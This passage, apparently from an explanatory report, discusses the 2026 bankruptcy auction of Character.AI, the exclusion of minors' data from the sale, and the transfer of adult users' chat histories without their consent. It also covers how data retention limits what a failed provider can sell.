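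Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's bankruptcy auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. Character.AI says the buyer will keep the service running, and that other users' information will move with it so they can still reach their characters and chat histories. It denies that it is selling to a data buyer. The court must still approve the deal and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

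Excluding minors' data meets one of the attorneys general's main demands. Their objections probably contributed to the exclusion, although the company gave no reason in its announcement. Adults get less protection. Some may be glad to keep their conversations, while others would rather have them deleted than give them to a company they never chose. Asking each person would have shown which they preferred, but the November contract was written to make asking unnecessary.

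The winning bid was roughly $1.70 per adult American account, and that also paid for the brand, the app and the AI models. People in Lin's experiment, on average, valued the single survey answer they guarded most at more than that. Some users might therefore have paid more to keep years of intimate chats out of the sale than the buyer paid for their accounts, but they could not bid in the auction.

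How long a provider keeps chats matters here as much as what it promises about them. A company that fails can sell at most a month of conversations if it deletes them after 30 days, and none if it never stored them.
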